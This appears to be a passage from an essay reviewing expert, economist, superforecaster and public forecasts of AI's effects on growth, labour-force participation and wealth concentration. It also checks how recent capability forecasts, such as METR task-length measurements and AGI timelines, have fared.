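Small changes in wording had large effects in that survey. The respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. The paper cautions that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

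### What do economists expect?

The most detailed economic forecasts come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They asked what would happen to the US economy, both overall and if AI reached particular levels of ability by 2030.

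Economists gave an average chance of 14% to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. This scenario is close to premise 1, but it describes what AI can do, not how widely employers use it.

| Economists' median forecast for 2050 | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid | 80% range if rapid |
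|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 58% | 55% | 45.5–61% |

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) summarises these figures and ranges. The participation rate was 62.6% in 2025. In the rapid scenario, economists attributed about half of the fall in that rate to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs, and expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a level last seen in 1939. The headline forecasts don't include the labour share, so they don't show how much of the larger economy workers would receive.

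The typical economist therefore expects most adults to stay in the labour force even if AI can do most work. This forecast supports skeptics who deny that people would run out of jobs. It is weaker evidence about leverage, which people can lose while keeping their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor think they expect larger effects on labour than most economists who study the subject do.

Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed more within each group than the groups did with one another. The experts' forecasts for 2050 differed mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Seeing how fast AI models improve may therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved.

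The groups differ more on harm and policy than on the pace of progress. The table combines the economic study with two of the institute's 2026 surveys, the one on major risks and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Question | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | 61% (economists) | 59% | 2 |
| AI will make people better at difficult decisions | 58.3% agree | 36.9% agree | 21.4 |
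| Chance that AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 35% | 27 |
| The government should guarantee jobs | 13.7% agree (economists) | 57.1% agree | 43.4 |

The public worries less than experts about a single disaster but more about people's ability to make decisions, which is closer to gradual disempowerment.

### How have the forecasts fared?

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked experts to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030. If task length doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, AI would go from three hours to eight in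 about five months. That calculation is rough because METR's doubling time is for tasks that models complete 50% of the time, rather than 80%.

Superforecasters have also raised their estimates of AI's wider importance. On a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06. The median expert now gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, expects it by about 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But the survey's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person, so employers could still find people cheaper after AGI arrives.

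The definition also makes the forecast depend on other people's opinions, because AGI counts as having arrived when most of the panel agrees that it has. According to a discussion below *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its first report on the panel because it had presented answers to this kind of question as ordinary probabilities, when they were predictions of what panelists would later say.

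In the survey that closed on June 10, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 later that month came closer to qualifying, and the institute said it would watch whether events around that model met its criteria.

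The economists' forecasts for 2030 and 2050 will take much longer to check. In the shorter term, a panel run by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) expects American unemployment to rise only from 4.29% in July 2026 to 4.38% in June 2027. The most optimistic quarter of panellists expect about 4%, and the most pessimistic quarter about 4.7%. Unemployment well above that range would count against the panel's expectation of a stable labour market, but economists would still have to separate AI's effect from that of an ordinary recession.
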